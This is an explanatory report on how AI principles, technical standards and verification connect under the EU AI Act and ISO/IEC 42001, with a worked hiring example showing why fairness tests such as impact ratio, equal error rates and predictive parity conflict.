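# How AI Principles, Technical Standards and Verification Relate, and Where They Come Apart

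## Principles, standards and verification, and how they are meant to connect

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices that societies use to try to steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it takes place at three levels. An AI principle is a general statement of what AI should respect or achieve, such as fairness, safety or transparency. A technical standard is a document in which the members of a recognised body agree on requirements, methods or terms for repeated use. Verification is any check, by anyone, of whether a claim is true or a requirement is met.

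Principles, standards and verification are meant to form a chain. A principle gives the reason for a rule, a standard turns the rule into something an engineer or a manager can do, and verification checks whether they did it. The people who translate one level into the next are rarely the people who wrote the first, so a check named after a principle may have less to do with that principle than its name suggests.

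### Who writes principles, and who writes standards

Principles come from governments, companies and international organisations. The members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted one of the best-known sets in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Google published its own list in 2018, and many other companies have published similar ones. These principles are not legally binding. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out that regulators around the world had mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations when the European Union opted for binding rules.

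People use the word "standard" for several kinds of document. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee, to which national standards bodies send experts. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs its own standards programme. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards, also with experts from national bodies, and they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary advice that organisations adapt to their own needs, and NIST does not certify them against it.

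In a standard, the choice of verb determines whether a provision is a requirement. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a document contains no "shall", a checker has no grounds to fail anyone. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), for instance, is a draft international standard, but judging by its title, its purpose is to advise.

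Standards also differ in what they cover. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, such as who is responsible, how staff record risks and how often managers review them. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Such a standard does not cover how well a product performs, so a company could follow it faithfully and still sell a system that makes bad decisions.

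### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

A company that sells software for sorting job applications can test the software itself, which is called self-assessment or first-party assessment. If a bank that is thinking of buying the software sends its own people to examine it, that is second-party assessment. In third-party assessment, an organisation independent of both does the work. The seller knows the software best but has the most to lose from a bad result. The bank has good reason to examine the software closely, though more for risks to itself than for risks to applicants. The independent assessor doesn't share either party's interests, but the company under examination very often pays for the assessment.

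Conformity assessment is the formal procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Either can be first-, second- or third-party. An organisation that says it has been audited has therefore told people very little until they know who did the audit and which criteria were used.

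People often confuse certification with accreditation. Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent to make such statements. For example, a software company might hold a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, and the certifier that issued it might be accredited by UKAS, the British accreditation body. ISO itself writes standards but does not certify anyone. Accreditation is direct evidence about the certifier and indirect evidence about the software company, but it is not evidence about any particular decision the software makes.

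EU law adds another kind of checker, the notified body. This is an organisation, often a private testing or certification company, that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment under a particular EU law. Regulators can also make their own checks and, unlike certifiers, can usually impose fines.

### Human oversight, from guideline to market surveillance

The EU has built the most complete system for connecting principles, standards and verification. Its requirement that a person be able to watch an AI system and step in shows how the three are meant to connect.

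Human oversight entered EU policy as a principle. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of outside experts appointed by the European Commission, published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven headings, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". The group described several arrangements that might count as oversight. A person might be able to intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and how to use it. Recital 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites the guidelines and describes the principle as meaning that AI should serve people as a tool and that humans should be able to control and oversee it appropriately.

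The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, places few or no duties on most systems, and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

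Article 14 is the one on oversight. In the text that the European Commission publishes, consolidated to July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
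- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something like one.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Apart from this rule, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not specify a reaction time, a tolerable rate of missed errors or a method for checking whether an overseer is paying attention.

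That omission is probably deliberate and follows a method that the European Ombudsman traces to 1985, when the EU's "New Approach" confined product legislation to essential requirements. The detail goes into harmonised standards, which are European standards that a recognised standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission finds that a finished standard matches the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats the provider as meeting the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's FAQ explains that public authorities then carry the burden of disproving conformity. The presumption is strong but rebuttable, and Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider must still comply with the law itself.

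No such standard exists yet for human oversight. By October 2026 only one AI Act standard, on quality management, had been completed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the others were still in development. DIN, the German standards institute, released a draft on human oversight for public comment in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In the draft's table of contents, the principle of "effective" oversight becomes a set of measures in three categories: review after the fact, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. One clause covers the timeframe for reaction, and another covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. There are separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. Two clauses concern automation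 bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British notice of the same draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

While they wait, providers can use guides such as the one on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Such guides may be useful, but following them does not give providers the presumption of conformity.

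The next step is conformity assessment, which takes place before the system goes on sale. In the simplest procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system also meets them, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which is also used on other products, such as toys and toasters.

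The last step is market surveillance, in which national authorities monitor systems already on the market and can demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. A provider that breaches its high-risk duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower maximums for small firms. The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, oversees many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

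Nobody yet knows how well this works for human oversight, since the duties are not in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the start date for high-risk uses on the Act's own list from August 2026 to December 2027, and for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators gave the delay in the standards as one reason.

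### Which systems need an outside assessor

The EU AI Act does not require an outsider to inspect AI before release for most of the uses it lists as "high-risk". The rules are in the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, which includes the 2026 amendments for regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity |
| --- | --- |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
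| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Listed uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes | The provider |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, which may be a notified body |

So the company with the CV-sorting software and the maker of a credit-scoring system both assess their own systems. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these uses, if it judges that self-assessment is failing to protect people and that there are enough notified bodies to do the work. A substantial modification to any high-risk system triggers a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

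In the biometric rows, a provider that has applied all of a harmonised standard no longer needs an outside assessor. Under the amended rules for regulated products, some manufacturers can similarly avoid third-party assessment by following standards, provided those standards also cover all the AI requirements. In both cases the law accepts a standard as a partial substitute for an independent check. That makes sense if the standard is precise enough to leave a self-assessor little room for wishful thinking. If it is vague, the provider still gets the lighter procedure, but the public has neither a precise standard nor an independent check.

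When a biometric system intended for the police or immigration authorities needs a notified body, the market surveillance authority acts as one. This is odd because the same authority first approves the system and then monitors its compliance.

### Accountability, and three places where the chain can break

Accountability requires more than checking. In a widely used 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, the body it answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes an audit report no authority reads has been transparent but not yet accountable to anyone. A certifier can question and judge, but its strongest sanction is to withhold or withdraw a certificate, which hurts the company only if customers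 or regulators care about certificates.

The chain from principle to accountability can fail at three points. The names below are this report's own labels, not established terms.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a principle means and what the standard or test requires. Human oversight, for example, is meant to ensure that somebody notices a wrong decision in time, but a standard might require only a stop button and a training manual. When the requirement is a number, the question is one of construct validity, or how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after. New York City's audits of hiring software rely on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Software that picked applicants at random would tend to score very well on it.

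The *verification gap* is the difference between what someone claims or requires and what a checker can establish. An assessor can confirm that a manual warns overseers about automation bias, but will struggle to show that the overseers remain aware of it when they are busy. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses the difficulty of enforcing this awareness duty, and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Much of that context depends on the deployer, whose workplace the provider's assessment may not cover.

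The *consequence gap* is the difference between what checks reveal, or should reveal, and what then happens to those responsible. For example, an authority might learn that a lender's overseers approve every output without reading it, send a letter, and drop the matter when nothing changes.

A failure at one point can hide a failure at another. If the standard requires too little, the provider passes honestly, the checker has nothing to report and no authority has grounds to act.

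Verification also influences standards, because the people who write a requirement know that somebody will have to test it. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wanted the standard on human oversight to set requirements that lead to verifiable outcomes, with criteria for testing whether the measures work, and with real people in the tests where necessary. It also noted that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) similarly praised that first standard for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

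Insisting on testable requirements is sensible, since an untestable requirement protects nobody, but it favours whatever is easy to test. Bisconti and Galisai observe that standardisation presupposes stable methods that give independent parties consistent results, and that AI makes this difficult because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. They propose testing whether measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, instead of expecting identical outputs. That may work for accuracy, but it is harder to see an equivalent test for an overseer's alertness, and drafters who cannot find one will be tempted to require a document instead. The draft oversight standard does at least include a clause on testing for automation bias.

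The evidence on these gaps is of several kinds, which vary in strength. Conceptual argument can show that a principle allows incompatible tests, but not how often anyone picks the wrong one. Comparing texts shows what organisations must do on paper, while observing standards committees can show how the wording came about and who took part. Field studies are the best source on what firms do under a real audit law, but they cover few places. Interviews add insiders' accounts, but only from people who agreed to talk. Scores that rate companies' commitments depend heavily on what the companies publish. Technical tests mostly yield behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's outputs rather than its internal workings or its developer's records, and the results may not hold under other conditions. Case reports and court rulings prove that a certain failure can happen and often show exactly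 how, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

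## Why a principle does not settle which test to use: the conceptual arguments

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed the lists converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against taking much comfort from this. Principles influenced medicine, but medicine had four things that AI development lacked: common aims, a professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong ways of holding people accountable. Seven years later, AI development has more of some of these.

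### How well the comparison with medicine has aged

A doctor and a patient want roughly the same thing, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells CV-sorting software has no such duty to job applicants. Its main duties are to its shareholders, and Mittelstadt argued that this turns ethical decisions into a competition between interests. The EU AI Act will require providers to build high-risk systems in certain ways, but they will still have no duty to put applicants first.

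It is less clear how much this matters. Toy makers owe no fiduciary duty to children either, yet product rules can still keep lead out of toy paint. Common aims also don't guarantee agreement. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Everyone in that field wants to end exploitation, but the interviewees' institutions and professions affected which concerns they recognised as ethical problems and which they acted on.

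Medicine also developed some of its ethical standards in response to abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, may never see the effects of their decisions, and can rarely trace a failure to one person. This part of the argument still largely holds. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 practitioners in 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethics principles still varied by role and region. This is weak evidence, since people can know a code well and ignore it, but it does not suggest that AI development is a profession with settled norms.

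The point about methods is more out of date. In 2019 researchers had tried out techniques for building values into software mostly in universities, and companies had little reason to spend money on them. There are now many toolkits and frameworks, and a certifiable management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but there is much less evidence that they work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a start-up that had about ten people in development and related roles and already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They drew 14 requirements from the AI Act and held a workshop where the developers worked out how to meet them. The developers gave priority to requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those that served verification as box-ticking. The result is only suggestive, because this was one company, its products were not high-risk, and Jarvers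 was also its AI governance officer. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list the lack of standardised audit tools and metrics among the obstacles auditors face.

Accountability has changed the most, at least on paper. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis in which simply having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The AI Act adds outside enforcers who can impose large fines, though its duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. The fines fall on companies, and AI developers still have no general equivalent of the medical board that can take away a doctor's licence. Mittelstadt did suggest licensing developers of high-risk AI. But he also wanted AI ethics to focus less on bad individuals and more on bad organisations, and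 fines for companies are progress towards that.

Mittelstadt's most durable argument, which does not depend on the comparison with medicine, is that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts". People can understand them, reason carefully and still disagree about what they require, because they start from different political and philosophical beliefs. To get from either concept to a requirement, people have to add facts about the technology and the place where it will be used, and a judgement about what matters most there. Mittelstadt concludes that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification, and that agreement on the principle does not carry over to the requirement. All 84 initiatives could therefore endorse fairness without agreeing on which test to use for it.

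Turning the principle into law does not settle which test to use. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate some of them. But *Standardised bias?* points out that the article leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

### Construct validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests

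In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply tools from the social sciences to this problem. They start with the construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To measure it, people pick something they can observe and assume a particular relationship between the two. This step is called operationalisation, and Jacobs and Wallach think many of the harms blamed on biased algorithms start there.

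Their clearest example is software that US healthcare organisations used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest needs, but needs are hard to measure, so the software predicted costs instead. A patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had worse access. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such system, they found that only 18 percent of the patients it picked out were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. A programmer who checked only how accurately the software predicted costs might have found nothing wrong.

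Jacobs and Wallach would have people ask two things about any measurement. Reliability is about whether similar inputs give similar results. A respected New York City teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the scoring model was unreliable. Validity is about whether the measurement captures the right thing, and a measurement can be perfectly reliable without being valid. They divide construct validity into seven aspects:

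| Aspect | What to ask | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score that jumps from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and leave out crimes that lead to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
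| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Healthcare costs partly reflect access to care, and so race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Equal predicted costs did not mean equal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers have good reason to believe? | Income mostly reproduces the known link between social status and health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes |
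| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | School districts used the scores in decisions about jobs, and teachers taught to the test |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure does not simply pass or fail. The framework is useful well beyond fairness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges, and the same questions could apply to any proposed measure of an advanced model's capabilities.

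The danger for standards is that an auditor can verify a number very precisely even if it is a poor measure. If a standard had required accurate cost predictions, the healthcare software might well have earned a certificate.

Fairness is harder still, because people may disagree about the aim itself, and data can't resolve that disagreement. By contrast, everyone who wanted to help the neediest patients could agree, once they saw the data, that cost was a bad stand-in for need.

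Jacobs and Wallach see this in the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, software that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe, the company behind the software, replied that Black and white defendants scored as high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both could be right about the numbers, because ProPublica wanted mistakes to fall equally on both groups, while Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for both.

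### One hiring tool and three tests of fairness

A hypothetical hiring tool screens 200 applicants from group A, of whom 100 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 50 are qualified. In both groups, it selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with 72 selected, at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants selected | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
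| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 100 | 15 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
| Total selected | 90 of 200 | 55 of 200 | 72 of 200 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Share of the qualified selected | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of the unqualified selected | 10% | 10% | 14.7% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 73% | 69% |

The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because qualified people have the same chance of being selected whichever group they are in, and the same is true of unqualified people. It does badly if fairness means a high enough impact ratio. Its ratio is 27.5 divided by 45, or 0.61, well below the 0.8 that US federal hiring guidelines have used as a rule of thumb since 1978. It also fails predictive parity, Northpointe's kind of test, because 89 percent of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 73 percent of those from B.

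Suppose the vendor wants to reach 0.8 without changing its selections in group A. It must then select 36 percent of B, which is 72 people, or 17 more than before. Only 10 qualified applicants in B are still unselected, so at least 7 of the 17 must be unqualified. If the vendor adds all 10, the tool selects every qualified applicant in B but only four in five in A, so its error rates are no longer equal. No other choice of 72 people would keep them equal, because applying A's error rates to B always gives 55 people. The qualified share of those selected in B also moves further from the share in A.

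The vendor could keep the error rates equal and still reach an impact ratio of 0.8, but only by making the tool worse. With these two groups, the tool would have to select unqualified applicants at a rate at least three-sevenths of the rate for qualified ones. If it selected 80 percent of the qualified applicants, it would have to select at least about 34 percent of the unqualified ones. A tool that made no mistakes would select 100 people from A and 50 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.5.

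This argument against the impact ratio assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. Employers rely on evidence such as managers' ratings or past hiring decisions, which may be unfair to B. Suppose that 40 of the 150 "unqualified" applicants in B could do the job, and that the tool selected 4 of them. Then it selected only 44 of B's 90 qualified applicants, or 49 percent, against 80 percent in A, and the vendor should have taken the low impact ratio as a warning. The impact ratio has the advantage that an auditor can calculate it from selection records alone, without trusting anyone's opinion of who was qualified.

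The three tests also leave out some ideas of fairness. Someone who thinks similar individuals should be treated similarly may object to a lower bar for B, whatever the group totals, although people also disagree about what makes two applicants similar. Jacobs and Wallach add that tests of parity between groups omit justice. The tool could pass all three tests while its users gave rejected applicants no explanation and no way to appeal.

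### Why the tests conflict in general

The conflict does not depend on the numbers in the example. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived it from an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into yes and no:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × true positive rate

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, which statisticians call the base rate, and v is the share of those selected who are qualified. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects, and the true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom it selects. For group B the right-hand side is 50/150 × 15/40 × 0.8, which equals the group's false positive rate of 0.1. If two groups have the same v and the same true positive rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.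 The result also requires that the tool selects at least some qualified and some unqualified people, so it does not apply to a tool with no false positives.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for tools that give each person a risk score. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly. They also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only if one of those two exceptions nearly holds.

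Neither theorem shows which property to give up. Someone who cares most about qualified people being overlooked will want equal true positive rates, while someone who wants employers to trust a recommendation equally for every group will prefer predictive parity. The choice depends partly on facts, such as how reliable the label "qualified" is and how much harm each kind of mistake does, but it also depends on values, and someone must have the authority to make it. Jacobs and Wallach object that when experts present the choice as mathematics, the people it affects most cannot see that anyone has made a choice.

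### Who should choose, and whether disclosure is enough

A standards committee could choose the test, but in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) doubt that it should and expect it to avoid doing so. Industry has great influence in such committees, and the general public is mostly absent. The committees' record also suggests that they will leave the choice to others. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, was originally planned as a standard that companies could be certified against. An advisory group then told ISO that it lacked the authority to set social obligations, which were for governments to define, and ISO published the standard as guidance only. In a 2021 technical report on bias in AI, ISO's experts declined to define fairness. ISO/IEC 42001 does allow certification, but it leaves organisations to set their own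 requirements for data quality.

If the committee does not choose a test, the developer or the user does so by default, possibly without telling anyone. Germany's Weizenbaum Institute objects to how much the AI Act already relies on private governance in its standards and conformity assessments.

Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default", in which a standard would require a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports but leave thresholds and trade-offs to local decision-makers with the legitimacy to set them. The hiring tool's vendor, for example, might have to publish every figure in the table above and explain how it decided who was qualified. The employer would then choose a test and give its reasons. This approach is practical because a committee can write "shall publish selection and error rates for each group" without agreeing on what fairness is, and an auditor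 can check whether the vendor did it.

The proposal still involves value choices, because somebody has to decide which figures go on the list. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* that the choice of metrics affects the kind of compliance that results. They expect purely quantitative metrics to produce superficial compliance. They also criticise the US Department of Defense for guidance that leaves complex ethical judgements to practitioners who may lack the expertise.

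With hiring software, the local decision-maker is the employer, who has its own interests. An applicant who reads the disclosure and disagrees with the employer's choice can do nothing about it unless the law provides a way to challenge it. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* goes further and argues that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because that requires a judicial decision. If this is right, disclosure is still better than a pass mark, since a judge can see which test the employer chose and why, but it is a much weaker safeguard where nobody can overrule the employer.

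### The objection that there is no gap to bridge

Some scholars think it is misleading to speak of a gap between principles and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, note that the field has produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to "bridge" the gap, yet the problem persists. They blame the metaphor, which suggests that principles and practices are separate, that people move in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes along the way. In fieldwork with three start-ups that were working on both, they found that principles and practices were mixed together, that people did not move in a straight line between them, and that the companies' values changed with time and circumstances. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos agree, and describe governance as continuing negotiation.

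Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that ethical choices often look like technical ones. An engineer who builds a detector for trafficking has to decide which features of an online advertisement count as signs of it. Some features that developers have used also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and some proposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A team that treats choosing features as a question of accuracy, and reviews the ethics afterwards, has made one of its most important ethical decisions before the review starts. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also trace how a concern has to be noticed, weighed and acted on before it can alter a system, and how it may shrink or disappear along the way.

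This is a good objection to the idea that companies start with finished principles and then merely fail to apply them. It also suggests that another toolkit may not achieve much if the people who know about the harm are not involved. It has less force against the idea of a specification gap, which only requires that a test captures less than the principle it is named after. The 18 percent figure in the healthcare example is evidence of such a gap, however the software's designers arrived at their values. A company can also negotiate its own values and still fail to meet a requirement set by law. Finally, three start-ups that were working on their principles are unlikely to be typical of the companies that regulators worry about most.

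### How much the choice of test matters

The theorems prove that certain tests must disagree when base rates differ, but the amount of disagreement depends on the numbers. Suppose 90 of group B's 200 applicants are qualified instead of 50, and the error rates stay the same. The tool now selects 83 people from B. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, and 87 percent of those selected from B are qualified, against 89 percent from A. An auditor could use any of the three tests and reach much the same verdict. Conceptual argument cannot establish how large the gaps are in practice, because that depends on whether real groups of applicants are closer to this example or the original one.

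## What the texts require: principles, laws and standards compared

The simplest way to look for gaps is to compare the texts, and researchers started with the principles. In the best-known survey, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched the web for guidelines, kept 84 documents, and sorted the ethical values in them into 11 groups. No value appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half.

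Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center followed in 2020 with *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They chose 36 prominent documents, including the OECD's and Google's principles, coded them by hand, and grouped the 47 principles they found under eight themes.

| Value | Share of Jobin's 84 documents | Share of Fjeld's 36 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
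| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Safety, or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The surveys' percentages are similar for transparency but far apart for privacy. Such percentages depend a good deal on who sorts the documents into themes. The gap is probably due partly to Fjeld and colleagues choosing documents for their prominence and counting a document towards a theme if it contained any of that theme's principles.

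Both surveys found much less agreement on what the principles meant. In Jobin's sample, the documents differed over how to interpret a principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Some of those that called for transparency recommended that companies disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing how they used data, what a system's limits were, or simply that they were using AI. Some principles also conflicted with each other. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, for example, but people with more control over their own data may withhold it.

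Fjeld's theme of human control, which appeared in 69 percent of the documents, covers quite different demands. Some documents called for a person to review automated decisions on request, some for people to be able to opt out of such decisions, and others for human control only in general terms. A company that sorts CVs could cite the same principle whether it offered applicants a review, let them ask for a human reader from the start, or gave a manager general oversight.

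Later surveys have not changed the picture much. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents in 2023 and again found that transparency was the most common principle. Du's doctoral thesis, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), compared EU, US, Chinese and IEEE documents from 2017 to 2024 and counted how often they mentioned various approaches. Binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. Such counts deserve little weight, since a government can mention cooperation repeatedly without committing itself to anything, but the thesis also found that emphasis on regulation increased over time in every region.

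### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A standard is supposed to be more specific than a principle. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023, is specific mostly about procedure. A company that sells CV-sorting software and wants to follow it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It decides which parts of the company and which uses of AI the management system will cover.
2. It sets its own objectives, such as treating applicants fairly, and decides how to measure progress.
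3. It assesses the risks to those objectives. It also assesses what its systems could do to individuals, groups and society, and takes the results into account.
4. It chooses controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks, and compares them with a list of 38 in the standard's Annex A. These cover matters such as data quality, documentation and information for users.
5. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including some and leaving others out.
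6. Its managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
7. It audits itself, managers review the results, and staff correct what went wrong.

An auditor can fail a company that has no risk assessment, or that drops a control without giving a reason. But the standard does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. If a company decides that an impact ratio of 0.6 is acceptable, records why, and regularly checks that the ratio stays at or above 0.6, it may well conform to the standard.

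The standard is designed this way because it has to work for a hospital, a bank and a three-person start-up that makes a chatbot, and no single list of thresholds would suit all of them. As a result, two companies can hold the same certificate after promising very different things. To find out what a company promised, a reader needs its objectives and its statement of applicability, and companies don't have to publish either.

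### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only within the scope printed on it, which can be narrow. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four of its many services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe.

The certifier's auditors sample a company's work by reading documents, interviewing staff and following some decisions through the records. They might check that the CV-sorting company tested its software for bias on the planned dates and that somebody acted on the results, but they do not have to run the software themselves. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has people and routines for catching problems, but weak evidence that a particular system is accurate, fair or safe. It also doesn't show how the system will behave after the next update, although it suggests that somebody is supposed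 to check.

ISO and the IEC published a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which already covers impartiality, yearly surveillance audits and renewal every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules on what audit teams must know about AI and how long an audit must take. These rules could make a real difference, because an auditor who has worked only on information security might not notice that a company had tested its software on the same data it used for training. Better-qualified auditors would make the certificate more reliable, but the certificate would still cover the same thing, the management system.

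### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was already in use, and European standards bodies can adopt an international standard instead of writing a new one, but they could not adopt this one for Article 17. Adopting it would have given providers a harmonised standard much sooner.

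The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 of the EU AI Act and decided that the standard was unsuitable for meeting the article's requirements and objectives. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman began in September 2025, the Commission explained that it had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and in the overall objective of the management system.

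The reply gives no detail, but the definitions of risk clearly differ. ISO's management-system standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the European standard that eventually filled the gap, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

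Suppose the CV-sorting company worries that its software may unfairly reject disabled applicants, and that a large customer may leave if the software becomes slower. Under ISO's definition, both are risks, and managers can weigh one against the other. Under the European definition, only the unfair rejection counts as a risk, so the company can't use the possible loss of the customer to offset harm to applicants in its risk assessment.

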